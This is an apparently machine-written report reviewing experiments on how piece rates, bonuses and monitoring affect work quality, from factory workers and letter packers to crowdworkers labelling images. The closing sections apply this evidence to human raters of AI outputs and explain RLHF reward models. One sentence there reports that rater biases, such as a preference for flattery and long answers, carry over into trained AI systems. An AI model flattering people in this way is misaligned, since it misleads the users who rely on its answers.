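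### Whether it matters that the employer can see

Hong and colleagues' argument that observability matters relies largely on comparison with other studies. The closest is Hossain and List's experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could observe quality and it did not fall. Using the same factory rules out many differences between firms, but the workers did different tasks, and some tasks are easier to do both quickly and well.

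A better test gives people the same task and varies how often someone checks it. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, did this with students who typed survey answers into a computer in Shenzhen, China. They note that in an earlier experiment by Lan Shi, forestry workers on a piece rate produced more with no loss of quality. Those workers had to redo any substandard trees that spot checks found, but Shi did not vary how intensively the firm checked.

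The researchers chose the 60 students by lottery from more than 200 applicants for a four-week internship. A second lottery assigned them to a morning or an afternoon shift. Each day, students on the morning shift had a 50 percent chance of having their work checked, while those on the afternoon shift had a 10 percent chance. Another firm had already typed up and checked the same questionnaires, so a computer could find nearly every mistake, whether or not a manager checked the student's work.

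For the first seven working days after training, students earned a fixed 50 yuan a day. Managers reprimanded those whose checked work was poor, but did not cut their pay. For the rest of the internship, students earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, less a fine if a check found mistakes:

pay on a checked day = 1.2 × questionnaires × (1 − 1.5 × error rate)

A student who entered 50 questionnaires with an error rate of 4 percent would earn 56.4 yuan on a checked day and 60 yuan on any other day.

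| | Fixed pay | Piece rate with fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, 10 percent chance of a check | 3.54% | 3.69% | +0.15 points |
| Error rate, 50 percent chance of a check | 3.54% | 3.37% | −0.17 points |
| Words a day, 10 percent chance of a check | 14,200 | 15,900 | +1,700 |
| Words a day, 50 percent chance of a check | 11,300 | 12,200 | +900 |

Error rates rose slightly among loosely checked students and fell slightly among closely checked ones. The difference between these changes, 0.32 percentage points, is statistically significant and supports the claim that piece-rate workers take more care when their employer is more likely to catch and punish bad work.

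The changes within each group are less certain. Every student switched to the piece rate on the same day, so the before-and-after figures also include the effect of practice. Comparing the changes in the two groups largely removes this problem, but it does not rule out that people respond to a piece rate differently in the morning and the afternoon.

The effect was also small, at about three errors per 1,000 words. One reason may be that accuracy was worth so little. If the student in the example halved their error rate, they would save 1.8 yuan on a checked day. With a 50 percent chance of a check, that saving averages 0.9 yuan a day, or three-quarters of the payment for one more questionnaire. With a 10 percent chance, it averages only 0.18 yuan. Unless students could check their own work very quickly, even those who were closely checked could earn more by typing faster. A larger fine might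 have had a larger effect, but the experiment did not test one.

It also had no group that was paid a piece rate without fines, so it can't show how far quality would fall if workers knew nobody would ever check their work.

### Checks without a penalty

While pay was fixed, the closely checked students made errors at exactly the same rate as the others, despite the reprimands, and typed about a fifth fewer words. Heywood and colleagues conclude that checks without financial consequences demotivate people. That may be right, but the closely checked students worked a morning shift and the others an afternoon shift, and students may type less in the morning.

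Students who found the work meaningful also typed more words and made fewer errors. Heywood and colleagues project that committed students on fixed pay with few checks would do about as well as uncommitted students on a piece rate with frequent checks. They suggest that an employer could select people carefully instead of monitoring them closely. The experiment did not test this directly, because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random. Some students may have found the work more meaningful because they were good at it.

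Rating AI outputs is more like data entry than like packing clocks or picking fruit, because it also involves many small, repetitive decisions at a screen. A company can check a typed answer against the questionnaire, but it can check a rating in the same way only if it already knows which judgement is right.

### Extra supervision in a car factory

Closer checking can have drawbacks beyond the time it takes. At the end of the internship, 77 percent of the students said they preferred the piece rate to fixed pay, but closely checked students were about 13 percentage points less likely to prefer it than otherwise similar students. The students could only state a preference, but Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, studied newly hired car workers in China who could leave their jobs.

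These workers earned mainly an hourly wage. The researchers randomly gave some of them a one-time bonus of 1,600 yuan, which raised their total pay over three months by about 16 percent. Some recipients knew about the bonus before accepting the job, and others received it as a surprise a month after starting. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned some workers to one extra visit a week from an outside monitor.

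The bonus led people to stay in the job longer and work more hours, but it did not improve their performance ratings. Because the bonus did not depend on output, the result does not show how workers respond to a piece rate.

The monitoring results are more relevant. Workers who received the extra visits got higher ratings from their managers and earned more in performance bonuses, but were significantly more likely to quit. Cai and colleagues calculate that replacing those who quit cost the firm more than it gained from the workers' better performance.

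The higher ratings may have several causes. Workers may have been more careful because someone was watching. Cai and colleagues think the monitors' feedback and guidance also helped, in which case the visits worked partly as training. If those who quit were the weaker workers, the average rating would rise even if nobody improved. The ratings are managers' opinions, which are less direct evidence than a count of defects.

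Extra checking seems to have improved quality in the car factory but not among the students on fixed pay. One difference is that good ratings were worth money to the car workers, while a reprimand had no consequences for the students, whose internship would end within weeks anyway. Observing work probably matters mainly because of the consequences for the worker. An employer who can see careless work but never acts on it, or whose workers will soon leave, may get little more care than one who cannot see it at all.

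The fruit pickers' sorting did not get worse even though the farm could not trace their mistakes, so traceability is not the only thing that matters. Quality probably fell among the flat-pay workers in the Chinese factories because the bonus made them much faster, working faster meant taking less care, and the usual spot checks could not trace a mistake to the person who made it. They made about eight extra mistakes per 1,000 opportunities, but that figure applies to simple manual jobs over a few days. Hurrying could do more damage in a job where each decision takes careful thought.

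## Can pay for one task improve work that is not paid for?

Indian pupils did better in science after their teachers became eligible for maths and language bonuses, perhaps because skills carried over between subjects. Performance pay may also improve unrewarded work by changing what workers believe about their employer. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest this is why temporary workers in their study packed fundraising letters more carefully on a piece rate than on an hourly wage.

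### Packing letters by the hour or by the piece

The packers came through an employment agency in the summers of 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned applicants to a pay plan at random, and nobody turned the job down after hearing the pay. Thirty-five workers earned $9 an hour, the going rate. Another 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or about $10.60 an hour at a typical pace. Each day, the two groups worked at the same time in separate, identical rooms.

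The workers matched each letter with its address label, read it to find out what to enclose, and packed the envelope. They also had to look up each address in a long list, so that no household would get two letters. The results were:

| Average per worker | Hourly wage | Piece rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 | 0.70 |
| Critical errors per envelope, such as the wrong address label | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
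| Other packing errors per envelope, such as a missing bookmark | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Recording errors per envelope, in the address list | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.007 |

One hourly worker accounts for most of the tenfold gap in critical errors. The hourly workers' error rates had a low average but a standard deviation of 0.17, which is possible only if one of them made about one critical error per envelope. The other 34 must have averaged about 0.005 errors per envelope, not far from the pieceworkers' 0.003. The p-value comes from a test that compares ranks, so a single outlier can't explain it, but the typical difference was only two or three errors per thousand envelopes.

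The recording errors are stronger evidence. Looking up addresses took time but little skill, and pieceworkers who skipped it could have packed more envelopes and earned more. They still made fewer than half as many recording errors as the hourly workers, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and education. However, each pay plan had only four sessions, and the researchers calculated the p-values as if people who shared a room were independent, although a strict supervisor or a chatty group could have affected everyone in the room.

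Complementary efforts don't easily explain the result, because the pieceworkers packed no more envelopes than the hourly workers.

### What workers may infer from a piece rate

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues build on a theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which workers learn about their employer from the pay on offer. Counting each person's output costs money, so employers who can monitor cheaply are more likely to offer a piece rate. The model assumes that these employers are also better at catching poor work, so workers on a piece rate expect closer checks on everything they do, including the parts that earn nothing.

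The earlier worked example can show how this might outweigh the multitasking problem. The piece rate is still 3, and quantity and quality still compete, with k = 0.5. Let f be the penalty that the worker expects to avoid with each unit of quality effort, beyond what the worker would expect on flat pay. The worker's best choice now satisfies

x + 0.5y = 3

y + 0.5x = f

| Expected penalty (f) | Change in quantity effort (x) | Change in quality effort (y) |
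|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −2 |
| 1.5 | +3 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | 0 | +6 |

Quality falls if the worker expects no extra checks, and rises once f is above 1.5. When f is 6, the worker takes so much care that output is no higher than on flat pay, which is similar to the result of the envelope experiment. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had predicted that both quality and output would rise, but their experiment supports only the prediction about quality.

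The explanation depends on workers believing that an employer who is good at counting output is also good at checking its quality. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that a different link between these two abilities could reverse the result, and that even their own assumptions allow other outcomes. The link is probably weaker where software does the counting, because almost any employer can then pay a piece rate, including one that doesn't know how to judge the work.

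### A laboratory test

The field experiment didn't vary what the packers knew about monitoring, so it couldn't isolate this explanation. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore ran 18 laboratory sessions at the University of California at San Diego, each with ten students who played managers and workers for 40 rounds. In each round, a manager had a 25 percent chance of being a good monitor. Good monitors could offer a piece rate at no extra cost and always caught poor quality, and a worker who was caught lost 30 points. Other managers had to pay 40 points to offer a piece rate and never caught poor quality. Workers saw the pay plan but not their manager's type.

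In half of the sessions the managers chose the pay plan, and in the other half a computer chose it at random. Everyone knew which rule applied. Some sessions kept students in one role, while others reassigned the roles every round. The approximate shares of workers who chose high quality were:

| Who chose the pay plan | Roles | Flat pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Fixed | 50% | 20% |
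| Computer | Rotating | 70% | 30% |
| Manager | Fixed | 30% | 80% |
| Manager | Rotating | 20% | 80% |

The payoffs explain why the pattern reversed. A pieceworker lost 20 points by providing high quality, so it was worth doing only if the chance of losing 30 points was above two-thirds. When the computer chose, that chance was 25 percent. When managers chose, the poor monitors offered a piece rate only about 1 percent of the time, so a worker who saw a piece rate had about a 96 percent chance of facing a good monitor.

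The students drew the right conclusion from a piece rate when the rules linked it to monitoring. This makes the explanation credible but doesn't show that it applied to the packers, who had to guess whether a piece rate came with monitoring. The researchers inferred what the packers believed from the errors they made.

### Higher pay as a gift

A simpler explanation is that the pieceworkers were grateful. They earned about $1.60 an hour more than the others. In the economist George Akerlof's theory of gift exchange, workers work harder in return for generous wages.

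To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues told another group of recruits that the job paid between $9 and $18 an hour, then announced after the orientation that they would all get $18. These 27 workers packed about as many envelopes as 28 workers paid $9 an hour, and made about as many packing errors. They made fewer recording errors (0.33 per envelope compared with 0.52), but the p-value for this difference was 0.06, and it rose to 0.16 after adjustment for the workers' characteristics.

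After the same adjustment, the gift's estimated effect on recording errors was about half that of the piece rate, although the gift was more than five times as large. Gratitude therefore seems unlikely to explain the pieceworkers' care, unless a small gift makes workers more careful than a large one does.

The packers also had reason to protect their reputations. The researchers told them they could return for the second day only if their work was satisfactory, and the agency was more likely to find further jobs for people who did well. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suspect that, because of these concerns, gratitude had little effect on the packers' work. But the hourly workers had the same concerns and still made about one recording error for every two envelopes.

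### Whether the effect should last

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues expect the usual trade-off between quantity and quality to return once workers learn how closely their employer can monitor them. In the worked example, f would fall to zero and quality effort would drop from 6 units above its flat-pay level to 2 units below it. An employer who relied on workers' false impression that they were closely monitored could eventually get worse work than under flat pay.

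How quickly this happens depends on how workers learn. Suppose a worker is 90 percent sure that the employer catches a quarter of all mistakes and complains about them at once, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it catches none. After ten mistakes without a complaint, the worker should be only about 34 percent sure. At the pieceworkers' average rate of recording errors, ten mistakes would take less than four hours. Someone who rarely made mistakes would learn much more slowly, so the belief that the employer catches mistakes could last longest among the most careful workers.

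The packers had little chance to learn in two days. However, the researchers sent nobody home after the first day, which may have suggested to careless packers that their mistakes didn't matter.

Studies of longer-serving workers fit this view. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite research by Johnson, Reiley and Munoz on bus drivers, whose pay did produce a trade-off. The drivers had worked long enough to find out how well their employer could monitor them. The flat-pay workers in the Chinese factories knew that managers couldn't trace their defects, and the quality of their work fell when they were offered a bonus. These jobs differ from packing letters in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. IZA World of Labor adds that experienced staff are more likely to understand how to respond to several performance measures at once, which could help them see which parts of the job they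 can safely neglect.

People who take a short rating job for an unfamiliar company may be as uncertain as the packers were. Raters who have made thousands of judgements for the same company probably know roughly how often anyone objects.

### Bonuses that seem within reach

The packers earned 20 cents for every envelope, but many bonuses depend on a result that a worker may not achieve. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) reports a six-week field experiment with live-chat customer service agents at one of the world's hundred largest companies. The agents handled several randomly assigned cases at once. Those in the bonus group could earn extra for resolving cases that the company classed as difficult, but not for easy ones. Compared with the control group, the effects were:

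| Type of case | Customer satisfaction | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| All difficult cases (bonus) | +5.8% | −3% |
| Hardest of the difficult cases (bonus) | −24.3% | +1.1% |
| Easy cases (no bonus) | +8.5% | −6.7% |

The improvement on easy cases is a positive spillover. The damage was to the hardest cases, which did qualify for the bonus, and the average for difficult cases conceals it. If the hardest cases were a tenth of the total, and customers would otherwise have been equally satisfied with all of them, satisfaction on the other nine-tenths must have risen by about 9 percent:

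(5.8 + 0.1 × 24.3) ÷ 0.9 = 9.1

The researchers think agents concentrated on cases where they expected to earn the bonus. Suppose ten extra minutes would raise the chance of resolving a moderately difficult case from 40 to 70 percent, and a very difficult one from 2 to 5 percent. If the bonus is $10, those minutes add $3 to the agent's expected bonus on the first case and 30 cents on the second. An agent with both chats open has good reason to leave the second customer waiting. More able agents and those with heavier workloads prioritized this way more strongly.

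This explains the neglect of the hardest cases better than the improvement on easy ones, which never earned a bonus. Perhaps agents who gave up on hopeless cases had more time for other customers, or the bonus made them work harder in general. They may also have settled easy cases properly so that those customers wouldn't come back and take up time the agents could spend earning bonuses.

It is also odd that satisfaction on the hardest cases fell by almost a quarter while repeat contacts barely rose. Agents may have been unable to solve many of these problems anyway, in which case the main loss to customers was the agents' patience and attention. Some customers may also have given up instead of making contact again.

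A call centre in the Netherlands did the opposite, paying for quality but not speed. Clemens and Sauermann (2025), in *Making the right call*, followed 388 agents at a telephone company that introduced a bonus in April 2011. The company called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were to recommend the company. The bonus rose as an agent's ratings passed a series of thresholds, up to 12 percent of the agent's wages for the quarter. Agents below the lowest threshold earned no bonus.

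On average, the bonus didn't improve ratings, and calls took about 25 seconds longer than their usual five and a half minutes. The results differed between agents who had performed well before the bonus and those who had not:

| Agents' earlier performance | Effect on customer ratings | Effect on length of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Better half | +11% | no clear change |
| Weaker half | no clear change | +11% |

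Clemens and Sauermann suggest that the better agents could reach the thresholds without too much effort. The weaker agents may have spent longer on calls trying and failing to earn the bonus, or stopped caring about speed because it no longer counted. Neither group became faster, so there was no positive spillover, but the better agents apparently improved quality without slowing down.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the company decided who was eligible. Agency workers, recent recruits and agents with few rated calls received a bonus based on their department's results instead. Agents who never became eligible averaged 3.4 rated calls in the month before the change, compared with 5.6 for the others, so their ratings depended more on luck. High ratings would therefore tend to fall more, and low ratings rise more, among ineligible agents than among eligible ones. This could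 make the bonus seem to help the better agents and harm the weaker ones even if it did neither.

### Longer meetings with farmers

The farm advisers in Punjab had no customer ratings, so the researchers needed another sign of quality. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2019) described their early results in *Carrots or sticks* and listed the effect on quality as an open question. They later used the length of meetings with farmers as a proxy, or indirect measure, of quality.

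The trial covered 131 administrative areas. In some, advisers earned a bonus by reaching thresholds in their digital activity records. In others, supervisors decided on the bonuses. In a third group, supervisors also decided, but senior officials received monthly reports on each area, including the supervisor's own work. The remaining areas had no bonuses. *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* reports that meetings grew longer under all three schemes.

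*Incentivizing Frontline Workers and their Supervisors* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, reports a clear increase in meeting length only for group training sessions. These lasted 62 minutes without bonuses and 12 to 14 minutes longer with them. Across all meetings, the increase was 5 to 8 minutes on an average of 52, and none of these increases was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

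Advisers paid according to their activity records made about 19 more farmer visits a month than the 22 made in areas without bonuses, and their meetings didn't get shorter. This is good evidence against the worry that advisers would fit in more visits by cutting each one short. The advisers with bonuses also worked almost an hour longer each day, so they had less need to take time from other parts of the job.

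Meeting length is a much weaker sign that the advice improved. Advisers could let a session run on without teaching anything more. In the areas that paid for recorded activity, longer meetings could also help an adviser reach the thresholds for hours worked and time spent on advisory activities, although Genicot and colleagues treat meeting length as unpaid. In the other bonus areas, supervisors could see the activity records when they decided who deserved a bonus.

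The figure for meeting length comes from the advisers' own phone app, which logged times and locations. This made it hard to invent a meeting, but the logs can't show what happened during one. Genicot and colleagues looked for suspicious clusters of results just above the bonus thresholds and found them for only one measure, the number of farmers at each training session, which advisers typed in themselves.

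Farmers' knowledge would be better evidence of quality. In a phone survey, farmers in the bonus areas did no better on questions about growing their crops than farmers elsewhere. The department had planned to update its advice but never did, so longer meetings may only have given farmers more outdated information. However, the survey sampled farmers in general, and only about 6 percent of those in the areas without bonuses reported an individual meeting with an adviser, so it could easily have missed learning among the farmers who had meetings.

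*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* reports larger harvests among marginalized farmers where senior officials oversaw the supervisors' decisions. Larger harvests are more convincing evidence of useful work than longer meetings, but they came from better supervision rather than from paying for recorded activity.

There is also some evidence that the bonuses didn't make advisers more selfish. In a game where they could donate part of 100 rupees, those on the activity-based scheme gave about 20 rupees and those without bonuses gave about 16.

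A separate trial in Punjab tested performance pay for property tax collectors, whose bonuses might have encouraged them to treat taxpayers badly. Khan, Khwaja and Olken found in *Tax Farming Redux* that rewarding revenue alone raised it by about 14 percent after two years, more than the other schemes did. Customer satisfaction, which this scheme did not reward, fell slightly at most and did not improve.

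### Which task to pay for

The choice of which task to pay for can matter as much as the strength of the incentive. In *Mission and the Bottom Line*, Giné, Mansuri and Shrestha (2018) randomly assigned workers at a nonprofit to one of two bonuses, one for the performance of its small-loans programme and the other for strengthening community groups. The loans bonus improved lending but harmed the community work. The community bonus improved both, though only for employees who worked alone.

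This one-way effect can be consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In the model, if two tasks compete for effort, a bonus for either one takes effort away from the other, but the employer sees results rather than effort. Stronger community groups may make people more likely to repay their loans, so an employee who spends more time on the groups and less on lending could still get better lending results. More time spent chasing repayments would do nothing for the groups.

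Suppose that a bonus for community work raises effort on it by 4 units and lowers effort on loans by 2, as in the worked example with k at 0.5. If each unit of community effort also improves loan results by 0.75 units, loan results rise by (0.75 × 4) − 2 = 1. A bonus for loans would raise effort on loans by 4 units and lower community effort by 2, so community results would fall by 2.

Giné and colleagues interpret their findings as reflecting both such links between results and how burdensome effort is. The lack of a benefit among employees who worked in teams is harder to explain. Team members may have left the extra work to each other, as teachers who share a prize can do, but the difference also suggests that a positive spillover may disappear when the employer organizes the same work differently.

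## What happens when the paid output is a judgement?

An inspector can spot a missing bookmark more easily than they can tell whether someone thought carefully before recommending an article for publication or choosing the better of two AI answers. A hasty judgement can look just like a careful one. The closest evidence on how pay affects such work comes from academic referees and from online workers who label images or check text. None of them compared AI outputs, but their jobs are more like rating them than packing boxes is.

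### Paying referees to meet a deadline

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first group had six weeks to submit a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks, but each referee earned $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took. The second and third groups differed only in the payment, so comparing them separates the effect of the money from that of the shorter deadline.

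Cash payments made referees faster without worsening their recommendations to the editor, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. This fits the idea that people maintain the quality of work that carries their name.

However, editors normally read the report to the authors too, and they know who wrote it. So even a referee who cared only about the editor's opinion would have had some reason to write both documents well. The small change in length is not enough evidence to show how much reputation mattered.

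Quality may also have held up for a simpler reason. An article mostly sits in a pile during the six weeks a referee has to report on it, so the $100 may have moved it up the pile without reducing the hours spent on it. Rushing the reading would not have earned the referee any more money, whereas a rater paid per judgement can earn more by spending less time on each one and completing more of them.

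An editor is also an expert and can often recognize a poor recommendation. An AI company may know which rater made each judgement, but knowing this protects quality only if somebody can tell which judgements are bad.

### Higher rates for each task

Much of the research on paid labelling uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where "requesters" post small tasks, usually at a fixed price each, and workers choose which to do. If a requester rejects a piece of work, the worker earns nothing for it and gets a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of other tasks. So even workers on an ordinary piece rate face some penalty for bad work if the requester notices it.

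Mason and Watts (2009) varied how much workers earned for putting shuffled traffic-camera images back in order, from 1 cent to 10 cents. Watts told The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, that the cameras took a picture every two seconds, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow (*The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*). Workers on higher rates completed more tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts attribute the lack of improvement in accuracy to anchoring. They think workers took the rate as a guide to what the job was worth, so those who earned more thought their work was worth more and felt no better rewarded.

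The better-paid workers stayed with the task longer, so they could do more of it without spending less time on each set of images. This makes the lack of a drop in quality at the higher piece rate weak evidence against the multitasking problem. A fairer test would fix the length of the working day, so that workers could raise their output only by speeding up.

The experiment doesn't show that piece rates are harmless either, because it changed only the amount paid per task. Whether they were paid 1 cent or 10 cents, workers earned more by moving on to the next task. Mason and Watts also tested one change in the form of pay, a quota that paid workers only once they had finished a whole bundle of items. It produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. But a quota still pays for output, so an employer can't infer from this result what would happen with hourly pay.

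Very high rates may encourage haste. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 49 percent said that higher payments would increase their effort. But one worker said that when the pay is extremely good, people rush to do as many tasks as they can before others take them all. This is only one comment, but the reasoning is sound wherever workers share a limited supply of tasks, because a slow worker loses more to faster ones when each task pays more.

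### When higher pay did improve accuracy

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay could improve quality. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The job paid 50 cents, but some workers learned after accepting it that they would get another dollar regardless of how many mistakes they found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who earned only 50 cents.

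Ho and colleagues think that workers feared rejection, and that the higher payment gave them more to lose. To test whether workers had this fear, they promised a random half of the workers that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. The differences they report imply these averages, measured from the group on 50 cents with no promise:

| Pay | No promise | Payment promised for one mistake |
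|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0 | −1.5 |
| $1.50 | +1.3 | 0 |

The promise made workers less thorough at both levels of pay, so fear of rejection mattered. But that fear doesn't explain the effect of the higher payment very well, because workers with the promise had almost nothing to fear and still found about 1.5 more mistakes when paid the extra dollar. Perhaps they did not quite believe the promise, or thought that a better-paid job deserved better work.

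In a second experiment, workers decided whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those paid $1.50 gave more correct answers than those paid 50 cents, whether they knew the full amount beforehand or learned of the extra dollar after accepting the job. The better-paid workers were therefore probably not just repaying an unexpected bonus.

Higher pay improved accuracy in these experiments but not in Mason and Watts's, and Ho and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks in earlier studies were easy or the instructions had already told workers what standard to aim for. Another difference is that they let each person do a job only once, so a worker who wanted to do more for the extra dollar could only do the same job better. Mason and Watts's workers could do more tasks instead, and raters with a long queue of judgements are closer to that situation.

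The improvement in proofreading was also expensive. Tripling the pay bought 1.3 more mistakes out of 20.

Money is unlikely to help if extra effort doesn't improve the work. Among proofreaders on the basic payment, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues saw no such link when workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with heavy accents. The handwriting was easy, and workers got 95 percent of the words right without any incentive. They got only 75 percent right with the recordings, but listening for longer apparently didn't help them understand the accents. Bonuses for accuracy made little difference to either task.

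Ho and colleagues recommend that requesters run a small trial on fixed pay and plot work quality against time spent before offering any bonus. This is cheap and sensible, though the plot can mislead, because the people who take longest may be the most conscientious or the least able. When people rate AI outputs, more time should help a rater who has to check the facts in a long answer, but may do little for one who lacks the knowledge to follow it.

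The trial also needs a way to measure quality. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved online work used tasks with objectively correct answers. An ordinary pair of AI answers has no known number of planted mistakes against which to check a rater's judgement.

### Pay by the item, the minute or the mark

Two workers can earn the same amount per hour and have very different reasons to hurry. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues studied this with a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. Each item is a graph of one star's brightness over about 35 days. A planet passing in front of the star causes a brief dip, and workers draw a box around any dip they think they see. The brightness also varies for other reasons, so it is easy to miss a real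 dip or mark a false one. Some graphs contained simulated dips, so the researchers could check the answers.

They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to earn a fixed sum per graph, per minute or per dip marked. Accuracy did not affect pay under any of the plans. For a pilot, the researchers chose rates that would pay $4.80 an hour to somebody who worked like the volunteers. But the paid workers went faster, and those who earned money for each mark made more marks. Average earnings came to $8.06 an hour with pay per graph and $10.99 with pay per mark. The researchers then cut both piece rates and repeated the experiment with 356 new workers, who labelled more than 17,000 graphs:

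| | Per graph | Per minute | Per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3.31 cents | 8 cents | 1.97 cents |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| Marks per graph | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| Share of true dips found | 45.4% | 49.7% | 48.5% |

Workers paid per minute spent 62 percent longer on each graph than workers paid per graph. They also found more of the true dips, and more of their marks were correct. This is the most direct evidence so far on per-judgement pay, because both groups did the same task for roughly similar earnings and the study was designed to vary only the form of pay.

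Workers paid per graph hurried because working faster raised their hourly pay. A worker who earned 3.31 cents per graph and took 21 seconds over each one made $5.58 an hour. Taking 35 seconds, as the workers paid per minute did, would have cut this to about $3.44. Workers paid per minute could take extra care without reducing their hourly pay.

The differences in speed are far too large to be chance. The evidence on accuracy is strongest for pay per mark. Workers paid this way got a significantly smaller share of their marks right than workers paid per minute, at every level of difficulty. Workers paid per graph did worst on the hardest graphs, where they found significantly fewer dips than the volunteers or the workers paid per mark. A hurried worker can still spot an obvious dip, so an employer who checked only easy items could miss most of the decline in quality.

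Workers paid per mark made about 40 percent more marks than the others, and more of those marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues suspect that some of them honestly saw more dips because each one was worth money. Combining several people's labels for the same item tends to cancel out random errors, but not a shared bias towards "yes". A company that paid raters for each fault they found in an AI answer could expect them to report too many.

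Paying by time also has drawbacks. At the pace workers kept when paid per minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, or 40 percent more than with pay per graph. An employer could instead pay per graph and spend the difference on more judgements of each one, which would help if different workers missed different dips but not if everyone missed the faint ones. Workers paid per minute were also inactive for about 15 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the others. They might have idled more if the software had not ended sessions after three minutes without activity.

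Other rules limited how far workers on pay per graph could cut corners. They had to spend at least five seconds on each graph and could do the job only once, for at most an hour or 200 graphs. Many workers said they stopped early because they were unsure about the quality of their work, often fearing that the requester would reject it. People who rate for months and rarely hear a complaint may lose that fear, and the gap between the two forms of pay could then grow.

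Unpaid volunteers found 51.8 percent of the dips, more than any paid group. The comparison is rough because the volunteers used a different version of the interface and some were keen amateur astronomers.

### Clearer instructions or more money

A rater can also get a judgement wrong because the company never explained what it wanted. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared the effects of better instructions and more money. They asked 307 people to label whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another received detailed rules, such as a maximum doorstep height of 2 centimetres and a requirement that ramps have a handrail. The instructions for a third group left out such details.

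A random half of each group could earn £3 on top of the basic payment of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. This was a bonus for accuracy, although the paper's subtitle calls it "higher pay", so the experiment doesn't show what a higher flat payment or a higher rate per image would do.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
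| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% |
| Detailed rules and bonus | 86.7% |

The detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, while the bonus raised it by about 2. The incomplete rules had little effect, so the benefit came from the specific details. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the detailed rules. This may be because the others were often unsure what counted as barrier-free, and looking more carefully at a ramp wouldn't tell them whether it needed a handrail.

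However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the general standard. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the labels that one of the researchers had given the photographs by following the detailed rules. Someone with only the general standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp with no handrail, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. Part of the gain therefore came from telling people how the researchers defined the right answer. An AI company that writes detailed rules for its raters may likewise get judgements that match its guidelines more closely without learning more about which answers people find useful.

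Sometimes an employer needs judgements that match a definition, and then good instructions look like a bargain because the company pays to write them only once, however many images it has. In this experiment, the detailed rules added 15 percent to the time people spent on each image, while the bonus added 27 percent and cost up to £3 a person. People with the detailed rules also reported trouble with fewer images, 14 compared with 18 under the general standard.

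In a later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), the same researchers argue that AI developers have an economic incentive to invest in both. Their experiment supports the case for guidance much more strongly than the case for pay in general.

They also suggest in the 2024 paper that a company could pay per image, so that slower, more careful work would not raise its labour costs. But the annotators would not be paid for the extra time, and they might hurry, as the Planet Hunters workers did when paid a fixed sum per graph. The company could then lose much of the care that the rules and the bonus had encouraged.

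## What does pay per judgement leave unmeasured in the rating of AI outputs?

A rater's choice between two answers matters beyond that pair, because companies use such choices to train AI systems.

### How a choice trains an AI system

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual process, in which a rater compares two answers that a recent version of the AI system wrote to the same prompt. The rater often marks a scale from A being much better to B being much better, but companies commonly record only which answer won. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

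The company then trains a reward model to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. Finally, the AI system writes many new answers, and the company adjusts it to produce more of the kind that score well.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores to how often raters choose each answer:

share choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

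The gap between the two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the share choosing A divided by the share choosing B. If 80 percent choose A, its score is ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 higher. Companies often have only one or a few judgements on each pair, so the reward model must rely on patterns across thousands of pairs, including habits that many raters share. Lambert warns that such biases, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery, easily pass to the finished system.

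Some ratings affect AI systems less directly. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google says its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Careless ratings of that kind could still mislead a company about which version of a system is better.

### What the count leaves out

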